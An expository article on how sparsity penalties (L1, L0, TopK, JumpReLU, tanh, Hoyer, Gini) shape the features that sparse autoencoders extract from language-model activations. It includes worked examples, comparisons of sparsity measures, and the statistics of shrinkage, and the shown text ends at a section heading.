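# How the choice of sparsity penalty affects the concepts found inside neural networks

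## How sparse features are extracted from a network

A neural network processes an input through a series of layers, and each layer represents the input as a list of numbers called an activation. In GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, the activation at each layer has 768 numbers for each token (a word or a piece of one). Any information the model uses about the token at that point must be somewhere in those 768 numbers, but nobody designed how it is arranged, and a single number often seems to respond to several unrelated things.

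In sparse feature extraction, researchers look for better units by rewriting each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set called the dictionary. An input's code is the list of coefficients for how much of each direction it uses, and most of these are zero. Researchers then look at which inputs use a given direction and try to match it to a concept, meaning a property of inputs that a person can describe, such as "mentions a cat". A learned feature is a direction found by the method, together with its coefficient. A true feature is a direction that the network actually uses to compose its activations, and outside synthetic data nobody has a list of true features to check the learned ones against.

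The restriction to "a few" directions comes from the researcher, who adds a penalty or a hard limit to the training procedure.

### Concepts as directions

The method assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which is that a concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across all the numbers in an activation. Under this hypothesis, the more strongly the concept is present, the further the activation extends along that direction. If the hypothesis is true, projecting an activation onto the direction measures the concept, and adding the direction to the activation changes the model's behaviour accordingly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, which applies to all concepts, from a weak version, which applies to some. Simple linear classifiers and steering experiments support the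 weak version. The strong version has known counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle within a two-dimensional plane.

A second hypothesis, superposition, is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so the extra ones must overlap. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses the example of three colours in two dimensions. Each colour can be represented by a unit-length arrow in a plane, with the three arrows 120 degrees apart. If only red is present, at strength 1, projecting onto the arrows gives 1 for red and −0.5 for each of the others. Setting negative values to zero then leaves only red, at the correct strength. If red and green are both present at strength 1, their projections are each 0.5, which is too low but still identifies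 the colours. If all three are present at equal strength, the arrows cancel and every projection is zero.

Overlapping features interfere little as long as few are active together, which is why the superposition hypothesis assumes sparsity. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to pass many features through a narrow layer and found that the networks do overlap them, in arrangements that include triangles, pentagons and tetrahedrons. These networks pack more features into shared dimensions when the features are sparser, as *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) also describes. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what carries over to real networks, and four years later Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis for large language models. Neurons can respond to unrelated concepts even when there are enough neurons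 for each concept to have its own, and dictionary methods can return interpretable features where there is no superposition. Finding interpretable features is therefore weak evidence that a network uses superposition.

### Many codes for one activation

Even if both hypotheses are true and the correct dictionary is known, the code is still undetermined. The dictionary has more directions than the activation has dimensions, so many different codes produce exactly the same activation.

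Take a plane and three directions of length 1: $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$. The activation is $(3, 4)$. One exact code is $(3, 4, 0)$, three units of the first direction and four of the second. Another is $(0, 0, 5)$, five units of the third alone. Any blend of the two works as well, so every code

$$(3 - 0.6t,\; 4 - 0.8t,\; t), \qquad 0 \le t \le 5$$

reconstructs the activation with zero error. The activation contains no information that could choose between them. A rule has to do it, and rules disagree:

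| Code | Non-zero coefficients (L0) | Sum of absolute values (L1) | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 0) | 2 | 7 | 25 |
| (1.5, 2, 2.5) | 3 | 6 | 12.5 |
| (0, 0, 5) | 1 | 5 | 25 |

Minimising L0 or L1 selects the third direction alone. Minimising the sum of squares selects the code that uses all three directions, and a researcher with that rule would report three concepts where the L1 user reports one. (L0 and L1 happen to agree here. They often don't.)

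The sparse answer may also be wrong. If $d_1$ stands for "mentions a cat", $d_2$ for "is in French" and $d_3$ for "is a recipe", then a French sentence about a cat can produce exactly $(3, 4)$, and the sparsest code will label it a recipe. Choosing the sparsest code assumes that such coincidences are rare. In practice the problem is harder than in this example, because the method must learn the dictionary as well as the codes.

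### The sparse autoencoder

The classical way of making this bet is sparse coding. Given a collection of activations $x$, it looks for a dictionary $D$ and codes $z$ that minimise

$$\sum_x \|x - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda R(z).$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. $R$ is the sparsity penalty, usually L1, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. In the 1990s Olshausen and Field applied this idea to photographs of natural scenes and obtained components that resembled the responses of cells in the visual cortex. But each new activation needs its own optimisation to find $z$, which is too slow for the billions of activations that a language model produces.

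A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces that optimisation with a small network that guesses the code in one pass. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, write out the standard version. The encoder computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big).$$

It subtracts a fixed offset from the activation, takes a weighted sum of the result for each feature, adds a bias and sets anything negative to zero (this last step is the ReLU). The decoder then rebuilds the activation as

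$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary directions. Training adjusts all the weights and biases to minimise

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

The L1 penalty is a substitute for L0, the number of non-zero coefficients, which is what people want to keep small. L0 stays flat under small changes of the weights, so it provides no useful gradient for training. L1 does provide one, but it also reduces the coefficients of features that are really present, an effect called shrinkage. Halving every coefficient and doubling the length of every dictionary direction also halves the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction or L0. The usual fix is to hold every direction at length 1.

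SAEs scale well. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) describes one with 16 million features, trained on GPT-4 activations.

Four variants matter most for what follows.

- **ReLU with L1** is the version above.
- **TopK**, which Gao and colleagues brought to language models, keeps the $k$ largest values in the encoder's output and sets the rest to zero. The loss then needs no sparsity penalty.
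- **BatchTopK** applies the limit to a batch of inputs: with $n$ inputs it keeps the $n \times k$ largest values across all of them, so that some inputs get more than $k$ features and others fewer. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, saw counts from 1 to more than 80 within one SAE. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces the competition within the batch.
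- **JumpReLU** gives each feature its own learned threshold, passes values above it unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, train it with an L0 penalty, and get round the missing gradient by estimating how the average loss would respond if a threshold moved slightly.

With the JumpReLU penalty, a threshold stops moving when a feature just above it reduces the squared error by about $\lambda$ on average, so $\lambda$ is the penalty for each active feature, in units of reconstruction error.

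By late 2026, the L1 version is used mainly as a baseline. Barez and colleagues find that JumpReLU and TopK are the most commonly reported types for models with 1 to 10 billion parameters. Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2, large open collections of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, use JumpReLU, while Llama Scope, for Meta's Llama 3.1, uses TopK. Transcoders are relatives of the SAE that predict a component's output from its input, and the openly released ones that *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) analyses include both JumpReLU and TopK types. BatchTopK is also in current use, for example in every SAE trained in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

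### The penalty as a prior

A penalty can also be read as an assumption about what codes look like before any data come in, which statisticians call a prior. The link takes a few lines. Suppose an activation is $Dz$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and suppose each coefficient comes independently from a Laplace distribution, a sharp peak at zero with tails that fall off exponentially: $p(z_i) \propto \exp(-|z_i|/b)$. By Bayes' rule the most probable code given $x$ is the one that minimises the negative logarithm of likelihood times prior,

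$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|x - Dz\|_2^2 + \frac{1}{b}\sum_i |z_i|.$$

Multiply through by $2\sigma^2$ and this is squared error plus L1, with $\lambda = 2\sigma^2/b$. A large $\lambda$ amounts to assuming noisy activations or small coefficients. (ReLU encoders give no negative coefficients, so only the positive half of the distribution applies.)

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, carry out the same translation for the other variants. With an L0 penalty, each additional active feature makes a code less probable by a constant factor, and all strengths of an active feature up to some maximum are equally likely. TopK assumes that exactly $k$ features are active, and BatchTopK assumes that $k$ are active on average. All of these variants make an assumption that is strange for language: every set of active features of a given size is equally likely, so "cat" together with "purring"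 is no more expected than "cat" together with "tax law".

The priors also assume that every position in a text is alike, and Lubana and colleagues tested this assumption. In two language models, the number of dimensions occupied by the activations rose steadily along the text, and the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance in an activation. An SAE with a fixed sparsity budget per token cannot represent either pattern.

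Gribonval (2011), in *Should penalized least squares regression be interpreted as Maximum A Posteriori estimation?*, warned that minimising a penalty does not imply a belief in the matching prior. The derivation above picks the single most probable code. One could instead take the average of all possible codes, weighted by their probability, which minimises the expected squared error. Gribonval showed that, for the removal of Gaussian noise, this average also solves a least-squares problem with some penalty, whatever the prior, and that this penalty is in general not the negative logarithm of the prior. The same penalty can therefore correspond to two different priors, depending on which estimate the user wants. Gribonval and Machart (2013), in *Reconciling "priors" & "priors" without prejudice?*, extended the result to general linear problems, which include estimating a code from a known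 dictionary.

An L1 penalty corresponds to a Laplace prior, but coefficients drawn from a Laplace distribution would never be exactly zero, because the distribution is continuous. The zeros in an L1 solution appear because the method selects the code at the peak of the posterior distribution. It therefore seems safest to treat an SAE's prior as a description of which codes the procedure favours, without assuming that anyone believes the coefficients follow that distribution.

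### Three choices under one name

When people say that they changed the penalty, they may have changed any of three things.

One is the mathematical form: L1, L0, a hard limit. This settles which codes count as cheap, as in the table above.

Another setting is the sparsity level, the average L0 at which the dictionary is trained. TopK users set it directly, and values from 32 to 150 are common. With L1 or JumpReLU it depends on $\lambda$, and the $\lambda$ needed for a given level varies between models. To get JumpReLU SAEs with about 16, 32 and 64 active features, Bussmann and colleagues needed weights of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on GPT-2 Small, but 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on Gemma 2 2B. A sparser dictionary is not always better, even when its reconstruction error is no higher. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary with $k = 1$ could reconstruct everything perfectly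 by giving each activation its own direction, but would be of no interest.

The last is the encoder. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes an SAE as sparse coding with an extra constraint, that the encoder must be able to produce the code. The three directions in the plane show how much this can matter. For an activation $(x_1, x_2)$ with no negative entries, the exact code with the lowest L1 uses as much of $d_3$ as will fit, which is the smaller of $x_1/0.6$ and $x_2/0.8$. That is 5 for $(3, 4)$, 10 for $(6, 8)$, and 0 for both $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$. A ReLU encoder, which has only one weighted sum, a bias and a cut at zero to compute this number, can't match all four values. Any setting that is right for $(3, 4)$, $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$ gives at least 15 for $(6, 8)$. A JumpReLU unit can get all four right, but it will then fire on at least one of $(6,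 0)$ and $(0, 8)$, where the answer should be 0. The error that remains because the encoder estimates the code instead of solving for it is called the amortization gap, and no change of penalty removes it.

Published comparisons often change more than one of these factors at once. Switching from L1 to TopK changes both the form of the penalty and the encoder, and it also changes the sparsity level unless researchers match it. Bussmann and colleagues criticize the original JumpReLU evaluation for comparing SAEs with significantly different sparsity levels, which happened because researchers can't set L0 exactly with JumpReLU.

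Hindupur and colleagues conclude that an SAE "determines what can be seen at all". If that is right, a list of learned features reflects the researcher's choices about as much as it reflects the network. To test this, researchers would need to vary the form of the sparsity penalty, the level of sparsity and the encoder one at a time, and see which features remain. They would also need to check whether those features are real or are errors that occur under every setting.

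## What counts as sparse

L0 and L1 are two of dozens of sparsity measures in the signal-processing literature. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) checks how fifteen common ones respond when a vector changes in six simple ways. It defines a vector as sparse when a few of its coefficients hold most of the total, which is different from having many zeros. For example, the vector [100, 1, 1, 1] has no zeros, but one coefficient holds nearly all of the total. Many disagreements between measures arise because some are based on this concentration and others on the number of zeros.

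### Six criteria from the study of incomes

Four of the criteria come from economist Hugh Dalton's 1920 paper on unequal incomes, and Rickard and Fallon added two more in 2004. The criteria are easier to follow if you think of the vector as a list of people's wealth, where more unequal wealth means a sparser vector.

- **Robin Hood.** Moving wealth from a richer person to a poorer one, without reversing their order, lowers sparsity. So [0, 1, 3, 5] should score as sparser than [0, 2, 3, 4].
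- **Scaling.** Multiplying everyone's wealth by the same number changes nothing. [0, 1, 3, 5] and [0, 2, 6, 10] should score the same.
- **Rising Tide.** Giving everyone the same amount lowers sparsity. [1, 3, 5] should score as sparser than [1.5, 3.5, 5.5].
- **Cloning.** Adding an exact copy of the population changes nothing. [0, 1, 3, 5] and [0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5] should score the same.
- **Bill Gates.** Once one person is rich enough, making them richer still raises sparsity. [0, 1, 3, 20] should score as sparser than [0, 1, 3, 5].
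- **Babies.** Adding people who own nothing raises sparsity. [0, 0, 0, 1, 3, 5] should score as sparser than [0, 1, 3, 5].

(The paper's own list of examples reverses the Rising Tide comparison and drops a 3 and a 5 from the cloned vector. Both are misprints, judging by its formal definitions.)

The six criteria overlap. Hurley and Rickard prove that any measure satisfying Robin Hood and Scaling also satisfies Bill Gates, and that adding Cloning implies Babies as well. To see why the first result holds, suppose you take 10% of every smaller fortune and give it to the richest person. This is Robin Hood in reverse, so sparsity rises. If you then scale up all the fortunes until the smaller ones are back where they started, sparsity doesn't change. The richest person now has more, everyone else has the same as before, and sparsity has risen, as the Bill Gates criterion requires. Since two of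 the criteria follow from three of the others, meeting all six is slightly less impressive than it sounds.

### How the measures score

Two of the fifteen measures do much better than the rest. Write $L_2$ for the square root of the sum of squares. For a code with $N$ coefficients, none of them negative, the Hoyer measure is

$$\text{Hoyer}(z) = \frac{\sqrt{N} - L_1/L_2}{\sqrt{N} - 1}.$$

The ratio $L_1/L_2$ is 1 when a single coefficient is non-zero and $\sqrt{N}$ when all are equal, so Hoyer runs from 0 (all equal) to 1 (only one in use). For the Gini index, sort the coefficients from smallest to largest, $z_{(1)} \le \dots \le z_{(N)}$, and compute

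$$\text{Gini}(z) = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{z_{(k)}}{L_1}\cdot\frac{N - k + \tfrac12}{N}.$$

Economists use the Gini index to measure income inequality. If $k$ coefficients are equal and the rest are zero, it equals $1 - k/N$, the share of zeros. Both measures fall, as they should, when the Robin Hood transfer changes [0, 1, 3, 5] to [0, 2, 3, 4]. Hoyer falls from 0.479 to 0.329 and Gini from 0.472 to 0.361.

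These are the results for the measures that matter most for SAEs:

| Measure | Robin Hood | Scaling | Rising Tide | Cloning | Bill Gates | Babies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | – | yes | – | – | – | yes |
| L1 | – | – | yes | – | – | – |
| Lp, with p below 1 | yes | – | yes | – | – | – |
| tanh | yes | – | yes | – | – | – |
| log | – | – | yes | – | – | – |
| Hoyer | yes | yes | yes | – | yes | yes |
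| Gini | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The Lp measure is $(\sum_i z_i^p)^{1/p}$. As $p$ goes to zero, the sum inside the parentheses approaches the number of non-zero coefficients. The tanh measure is the sum of $\tanh(az_i)$, a curve that rises steeply from zero and then flattens at 1, and the log measure is the sum of $\log(1 + z_i^2)$.

The results in the L0 row depend on how L0 is defined. Hurley and Rickard count the zeros, so adding a zero raises the score and L0 satisfies the Babies criterion. SAE researchers count the non-zero coefficients, which adding a zero doesn't change, so their version of L0 satisfies only Scaling.

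Another entry in their full table looks wrong. The table lists the plain ratio $L_2/L_1$ as failing Rising Tide and Hoyer as passing. But for vectors with the same number of entries, Hoyer goes up exactly when $L_2/L_1$ does, so the two must get the same result. On the test vectors, the ratio drops from 0.657 to 0.637, so it passes.

Gini was the only one of the fifteen to meet all six criteria. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks from a Sparsity Perspective*, later added the PQ Index, which also meets all six:

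$$I_{p,q}(z) = 1 - N^{\frac1q - \frac1p}\,\frac{L_p}{L_q}, \qquad p \le 1 < q.$$

With $p = 1$ and $q = 2$, the PQ Index equals Hoyer multiplied by $(\sqrt{N} - 1)/\sqrt{N}$. When [0, 1, 3, 5] is joined to a copy of itself, Hoyer falls from 0.479 to 0.370, while the PQ Index stays at 0.239. For a dictionary of 16,384 directions the factor is 127/128, so in SAE work the scores from Hoyer, which meets five of the criteria, and the PQ Index, which meets all six, differ by less than 1%.

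### Shrinking the code and lengthening the directions

L1 does not satisfy Scaling, so training could lower an L1 penalty just by shrinking the codes and lengthening the directions. The usual fix is to keep every direction at length 1, as *IRIS* (2026), a study of image models, still does. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, points out that direction lengths also affect comparisons between dictionaries. A coefficient of 1 changes the activation more in an SAE with longer directions.

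The other remedy is to let the lengths vary and charge for them. In the April issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), informal notes from the interpretability team at the company that makes the Claude models, the penalty became

$$\lambda \sum_i |z_i|\,\|d_i\|_2,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction that goes with coefficient $z_i$. Halving the coefficient and doubling the direction now leaves the penalty where it was. The team thought this was the most important change to its training setup since its 2023 paper *Towards Monosemanticity*.

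Both remedies stop the trade between code and dictionary, but L1 still charges twice as much for an activation that is twice as large. It also still causes shrinkage. The January issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) keeps the product of coefficient and length but puts it inside a tanh:

$$\lambda \sum_i \tanh\big(c\,|z_i|\,\|d_i\|_2\big), \qquad c = 4.$$

With $c = 4$, the penalty is 0.76 for a product of 0.25, 0.96 for a product of 0.5, and almost 1 for anything above 1. The penalty is therefore close to a count of active features, except for the weakest ones, but it still has the slope near zero that L0 lacks. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used the same form of penalty for cross-layer transcoders, including some trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features in these transcoders read from one layer and contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones.

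The tanh penalty also fails Scaling, because its curve flattens at a fixed size, so the size of the activations matters. Before training, Anthropic multiplies each dataset by a constant that sets the average length of an activation to the square root of its number of dimensions, so that a given $\lambda$ means the same thing for models of different sizes.

### When L0 and L1 choose different features

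L1 also fails Robin Hood. It depends only on the total, so it gives [0, 1, 3, 5] and [0, 2, 3, 4] the same penalty, since both add up to 9. A measure with $p$ below 1 distinguishes them. With $p = 1/2$, the square roots add up to 4.97 for the first vector and 5.15 for the second, so the more concentrated vector gets the lower penalty. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) uses this value of $p$ in its SAEs for the language model Mistral 7B. The log measure can also fail Robin Hood when coefficients are small. It scores [0.31, 0.99, 2] as sparser than [0.3, 1, 2], although the only change is that 0.01 has moved from the middle coefficient to the smallest.

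A tie between two vectors might seem harmless. But L0 and L1 can also prefer opposite codes for the same activation. Take the activation (1, 1, 1) and a dictionary of five directions, all of length 1: the three axes, plus

$$u = (0.901, -0.324, 0.289), \qquad v = (-0.324, 0.901, 0.289).$$

The angle between $u$ and $v$ is 120 degrees, and their sum points along (1, 1, 1) with length 1. The activation itself has length $\sqrt3$, so it equals $\sqrt3\,u + \sqrt3\,v$. It also equals one unit of each axis. The two codes compare like this:

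| | Three axes | u and v |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero coefficients | 1, 1, 1 | 1.73, 1.73 |
| L0 | **3** | **2** |
| L1 | **3** | **3.46** |
| Sum of square roots | 3 | 2.63 |
| Hoyer (higher is sparser) | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Gini (higher is sparser) | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Every other exact code without negative coefficients has an L0 above 2 and an L1 above 3. A researcher who minimises L0 would therefore report two features, while one who minimises L1 would report three completely different features.

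A code can be pictured as a route from the origin to the activation, made of straight stretches along dictionary directions. When all directions have length 1, L0 is the number of stretches and L1 is the length of the route. The directions $u$ and $v$ partly cancel each other. Every unit of $u$ goes 0.324 backwards along the second axis, and $v$ has to make up for it. This makes the route longer, which increases L1 but not L0.

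The Hoyer, Gini and square-root measures all give the same result as L0 here: the code using $u$ and $v$ is sparser. That doesn't make $u$ and $v$ the true features. If the network built this activation from the three axes, the sparser code misidentifies the features it used.

With a tanh penalty, the answer depends on the strength of the activation. If the penalty is the plain sum of $\tanh(z_i)$, then for (1, 1, 1) it is 2.28 using the axes and 1.88 using the pair $u$, $v$, so the pair has the lower penalty. For (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which points the same way at half the strength, the penalty is 1.39 using the axes and 1.40 using the pair, so the axes are slightly lower. The same mixture would therefore be explained by the pair when it is strong and by the axes when it is weak. With $c = 4$, the switch comes at about 0.13 on each axis, so the change in explanation would affect only weak signals.

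### Do the criteria suit dictionaries?

Hurley and Rickard recommend Gini. They admit that Cloning is debatable for some applications, and note that Gini and Hoyer both satisfy all the criteria that still apply when the number of coefficients is fixed. This seems sensible for comparing whole populations of incomes, but a code in an SAE differs from a list of incomes in some ways that matter.

The biggest difference is that a code has to reconstruct an activation. Moving one unit from the fourth coefficient to the second changes the reconstruction by $d_2 - d_4$, so [0, 1, 3, 5] and [0, 2, 3, 4] normally describe different activations. An SAE only has to choose among codes that reconstruct the same activation about equally well, and the dictionary determines which codes those are. None of the six criteria take the dictionary into account, which is why L1 can satisfy only one of them and still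 provably find the true code under suitable conditions on the dictionary.

A sparser description can be a worse account of the network. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model that computes Boolean functions and whose true computation is known. The transcoders can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts and still match the model's output. Widely used sparsity penalties can encourage this replacement.

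Babies and Cloning look odd for dictionaries as well. Under Babies, adding directions that never fire to a dictionary makes its codes sparser, but interpretability researchers call these directions dead features and regard them as waste. A code with 50 equal active features has a Gini score of 0.9969 in a dictionary of 16,384 and 0.99995 in a dictionary of a million. Doubling the number of active features in the smaller dictionary lowers the score only to 0.9939. Every realistic SAE scores in a narrow band near 1, where dictionary size affects the score as much as the number of active features does. Under Cloning, a code with three active features out of four is as sparse as one with six out of eight, although understanding the second code means reading about twice as many features.

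Suppose two codes use a dictionary of 1,000 directions. Code A has one coefficient of 100 and 49 coefficients of 1, while code B has five coefficients of 10. A is sparser by the Hoyer measure (0.984 against 0.960), because one feature dominates it. B is sparser by the Gini index (0.995 against 0.983) and by L0, which counts nonzero coefficients (5 against 50). Which ranking is right depends on whether A's 49 small coefficients carry information, and a formula can't settle that. So even the two best performers in the comparison can disagree about which code is sparser when one has ten times as many active features as the other.

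All three measures are also undefined for an all-zero vector, which JumpReLU SAEs can return as a code. Hoyer and Gini divide by zero in this case. Diao and colleagues, who leave the PQ Index undefined here, consider the vector sparse if one counts important elements but dense if one looks at how energy is distributed.

### Measuring is not the same as training

Besides ranking codes correctly, a penalty has to push coefficients in a useful direction during training, and the criteria barely cover this. With a fixed dictionary, squared error plus L1 is convex, so an optimiser can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best solution. Lp with $p$ below 1, tanh and $L_1/L_2$ all lack this guarantee. *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (Sheng, Zhang and Diao, 2025), which uses sparsity measures to score unequal treatment of social groups, shows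 that for a fixed total, Gini consists of flat pieces joined at edges, whereas the PQ Index is smooth. With Gini, the push on a coefficient therefore depends only on its rank and jumps when it swaps places with another coefficient.

For the ratio $L_1/L_2$, which one minimises to raise Hoyer, the slope with respect to one coefficient is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_i}\frac{L_1}{L_2} = \frac{1}{L_2}\left(1 - \frac{z_i L_1}{L_2^2}\right).$$

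The Hoyer penalty's gradient changes sign at $z_i = L_2^2/L_1$. For [0, 1, 3, 5] that is 35/9, or about 3.9, so the penalty pushes the 1 and the 3 down and the 5 up. L1 would push all three down equally, and tanh would push mostly on the small ones. A Hoyer penalty therefore removes the pressure to shrink the whole code, but adds a pressure to increase its largest coefficient, which only the reconstruction error limits.

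A better measure of sparsity can make a worse penalty, as Anthropic's first attempt with tanh shows. In the February 2024 *Circuits Updates*, the team cited Hurley and Rickard and tried a tanh penalty in place of L1. The resulting SAEs did better on the trade-off between L0 and how much of the model's performance survives the reconstruction, often by a wide margin. But their features were much harder to interpret. The team traced this to a large number of features that fired very often, some on more than 10% of inputs, and could not fix it by changing the settings. The tanh penalty that Anthropic adopted a year later came with JumpReLU thresholds, a new initialisation and a small extra penalty on features that don't fire. The team did not test all of these changes separately, so it is hard to know which of them made tanh workable.

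That failure also shows that "sparse" is ambiguous. A sparsity measure can apply to the coefficients of one input across all features, or to the coefficients of one feature across many inputs, and a low value for one doesn't guarantee a low value for the other. Suppose a dictionary has four features, and the first fires on each of four inputs while the others never fire. Each code has one non-zero coefficient, so by L0 the codes are as sparse as they can be without being empty. But the first feature's firing doesn't distinguish one input from another.

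Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, measure the sparsity of each feature over a batch of text. Each feature is a product of two weighted sums of the activation, and the penalty is the feature's density, defined as one minus its Hoyer measure. They chose Hoyer because an L1 penalty on its own is lowest when every coefficient is zero. On one layer of the small language model Qwen3-0.6B, the penalty reduced density from 0.6 to 0.2 without worsening reconstruction. About 2% of the features stayed dense even under the strongest penalty. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) subtracts a learned offset from each feature before computing the measure. Adding a constant to all of a feature's values then makes no difference once the offset has adjusted, so this version intentionally does not satisfy Rising Tide.

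A high Gini can be a bad sign when it measures how unevenly an SAE uses its features. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) compute it this way, over the whole dictionary, in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*. On synthetic data whose true directions were very similar, TopK left more than 95% of the dictionary dead at typical sparsity levels. Any such dictionary has a usage Gini above 0.95, which would look excellent as a score for a single code.

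Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) provide the most direct evidence on Hoyer as an SAE penalty in *Beyond the Hard Budget*. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 features on three image models and two datasets, with 32, 64 or 128 active features, and added one of two penalties on the encoder's values before TopK selection. One penalty was the ratio $L_1/L_2$, and the other was plain L1, applied only to the values that TopK would discard so that it didn't directly shrink the coefficients in use. They scored each feature by how similar the images that activate it are to one another.

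Both penalties helped in nearly every setting. For the image model CLIP on ImageNet with 64 active features, the average score rose from 0.464 to 0.483 with the ratio and to 0.505 with L1. L1 scored higher than the ratio in all 18 settings, but the ratio gave better reconstruction in all of them. The ratio also tended to leave more features dead. In one setting it left 254, compared with 140 with no penalty and 83 with L1. L1 produced more coherent features even though it passes only one of the six criteria and the ratio passes nearly all of them. However, the two penalties act on different values, so this isn't a clean comparison of the formulas.

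## How the L1 penalty distorts feature strengths

For a single feature, the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes is easy to work out.

### Soft and hard thresholding

Suppose an activation contains one feature at strength $x$, and the dictionary already has the right direction, with length 1. Only the coefficient $f \ge 0$ is left to choose, and it should minimise

$$(x - f)^2 + \lambda f.$$

The derivative of the loss $(x - f)^2 + \lambda f$ with respect to $f$ is $-2(x - f) + \lambda$, which is zero at $f = x - \lambda/2$. If $x$ is below $\lambda/2$, that value is negative, and the best allowed coefficient is 0. With $\lambda = 1$, a true strength of 1 comes out as 0.5. The correct coefficient, $f = 1$, has no error but a penalty of 1, while $f = 0.5$ has an error of 0.25 and a penalty of 0.5, for a lower total of 0.75. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the trade-off is the same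 for every example.

With two orthogonal features, the problem splits into two single-feature problems. If the strengths are 1.0 and 0.3 and $\lambda = 0.8$, the penalty lowers the first by 0.4 to 0.6 and reduces the second to zero. If two active features have directions with cosine similarity $c$, the penalty lowers each coefficient by $(\lambda/2)/(1 + c)$. For the pair $u$, $v$ at 120 degrees in the previous section, $c = -0.5$, so each coefficient falls by $\lambda$, twice as much as for an orthogonal pair.

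Subtracting a constant and cutting off at zero is called soft thresholding. An L0 penalty leads to hard thresholding instead. The penalty adds a fixed $\lambda$ to the loss for each non-zero coefficient, so the best choice is $f = x$ if $x^2 > \lambda$, and 0 otherwise. Setting $\lambda = 0.16$ puts the cutoff at 0.4 again. The weak feature is still set to 0, but the strong one keeps its full strength of 1.0.

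The disadvantage of hard thresholding is that its output jumps at the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.4, an input of 0.39 gives 0 and an input of 0.41 gives 0.41, whereas soft thresholding gives 0 and 0.01. A little noise near the cutoff can therefore switch a feature on at substantial strength.

### What statisticians ask of a penalty

Statisticians have known about this bias for decades. Robert Tibshirani's 1996 method for regression with an L1 penalty even has it in the name: lasso stands for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator". In 2001 Jianqing Fan and Runze Li proposed three properties that a good penalty should have:

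- **Unbiasedness:** it leaves large coefficients alone.
- **Sparsity:** it sets small coefficients to exactly zero.
- **Continuity:** a small change in the data never makes a coefficient jump.

The L1 penalty sets small values to zero and its output changes continuously with the input, but it also shrinks large values. Hard thresholding sets small values to zero without shrinking large ones, but its output jumps at the threshold. To set small values to zero without either problem, a penalty has to be steep near zero and flat for large values, with a gradual transition between them.

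Fan and Li's penalty, SCAD (smoothly clipped absolute deviation), matches L1 for small coefficients and then levels off. MCP (the minimax concave penalty), which Cun-Hui Zhang published in 2010, levels off from the start. Hui Zou's adaptive lasso of 2006 keeps the L1 form but divides each coefficient's penalty by a first estimate of that coefficient, so it penalizes large coefficients at a lower rate. The simplest remedy is refitting, which uses L1 only to choose the non-zero coefficients and then re-estimates their sizes without a penalty.

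This table compares the penalties for orthogonal directions, with every cutoff set at 0.4. The shape parameter is 3.7 for SCAD, the usual value, and 3 for MCP. The adaptive lasso uses the unpenalised value as its first estimate.

| True strength | L1 | Adaptive lasso | SCAD | MCP | Hard threshold, or L1 then refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
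| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2.0 | 1.60 | 1.92 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The remedies correct the strengths of features that pass the cutoff, but they don't recover features below it, such as the one at 0.3, unless the researcher also lowers the penalty. They have drawbacks too. SCAD and MCP make the penalty non-convex. Refitting brings back the jump at the cutoff, and for orthogonal directions it gives exactly the same result as hard thresholding.

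### Shrinkage in sparse autoencoders

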